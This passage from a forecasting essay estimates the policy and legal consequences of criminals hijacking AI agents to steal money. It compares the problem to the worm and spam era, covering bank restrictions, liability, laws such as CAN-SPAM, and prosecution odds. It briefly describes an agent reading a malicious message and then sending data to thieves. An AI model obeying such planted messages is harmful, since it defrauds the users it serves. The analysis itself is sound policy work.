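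The restrictions may not reduce total harm. Blocking port 25 cut spam from the networks that did it but barely changed the world's total. The same could happen here if thieves move from bank accounts to shops, wallets and email. The chance that a large bank publishes figures by the end of 2028 showing that its restrictions reduced fraud is perhaps only 10 to 20 percent, mainly because banks rarely publish such figures.

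The worm years give little reason for optimism about liability (forecast 8), since nobody made Microsoft pay for Blaster or Sasser. Cash machines are a better precedent, because American banks, which usually had to refund disputed withdrawals, had less fraud than British ones. A regulator could apply a similar rule to agents without a new law. The European directive leaves out lost savings, and JPMorgan has already told customers that they will bear such losses, so the first cases will probably be hard to win. The forecast runs to 2030 because lawsuits are slow. It would also fail if companies refunded every victim who complained, because no case would then reach a ruling.

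The last forecast multiplies two probabilities. The chance that the US or the EU adopts a law aimed at the hijacking of agents by the end of 2029 is about 45 to 65 percent, and it would be higher after a large theft. For comparison, Congress passed CAN-SPAM within five months of Blaster, though it had been working on spam for longer. If such a law passes, the chance that no court has convicted anyone for the largest campaign a year later is about 80 to 90 percent. The product is the 35 to 60 percent in the table.

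The second step is based on the worm years, when CAN-SPAM mostly constrained honest businesses and police never publicly identified who wrote several of the largest worms.

Investigators will have better records this time if the victims used hosted agents. Meta and OpenAI can see which message an agent read before it acted, when the message arrived and where the agent sent the data. In 2003 that evidence was scattered over thousands of home computers whose owners did not know the machines were infected. The records would lead police to an email account and a cryptocurrency wallet, but police would still have to find the person who controls them, possibly in a country that rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals.
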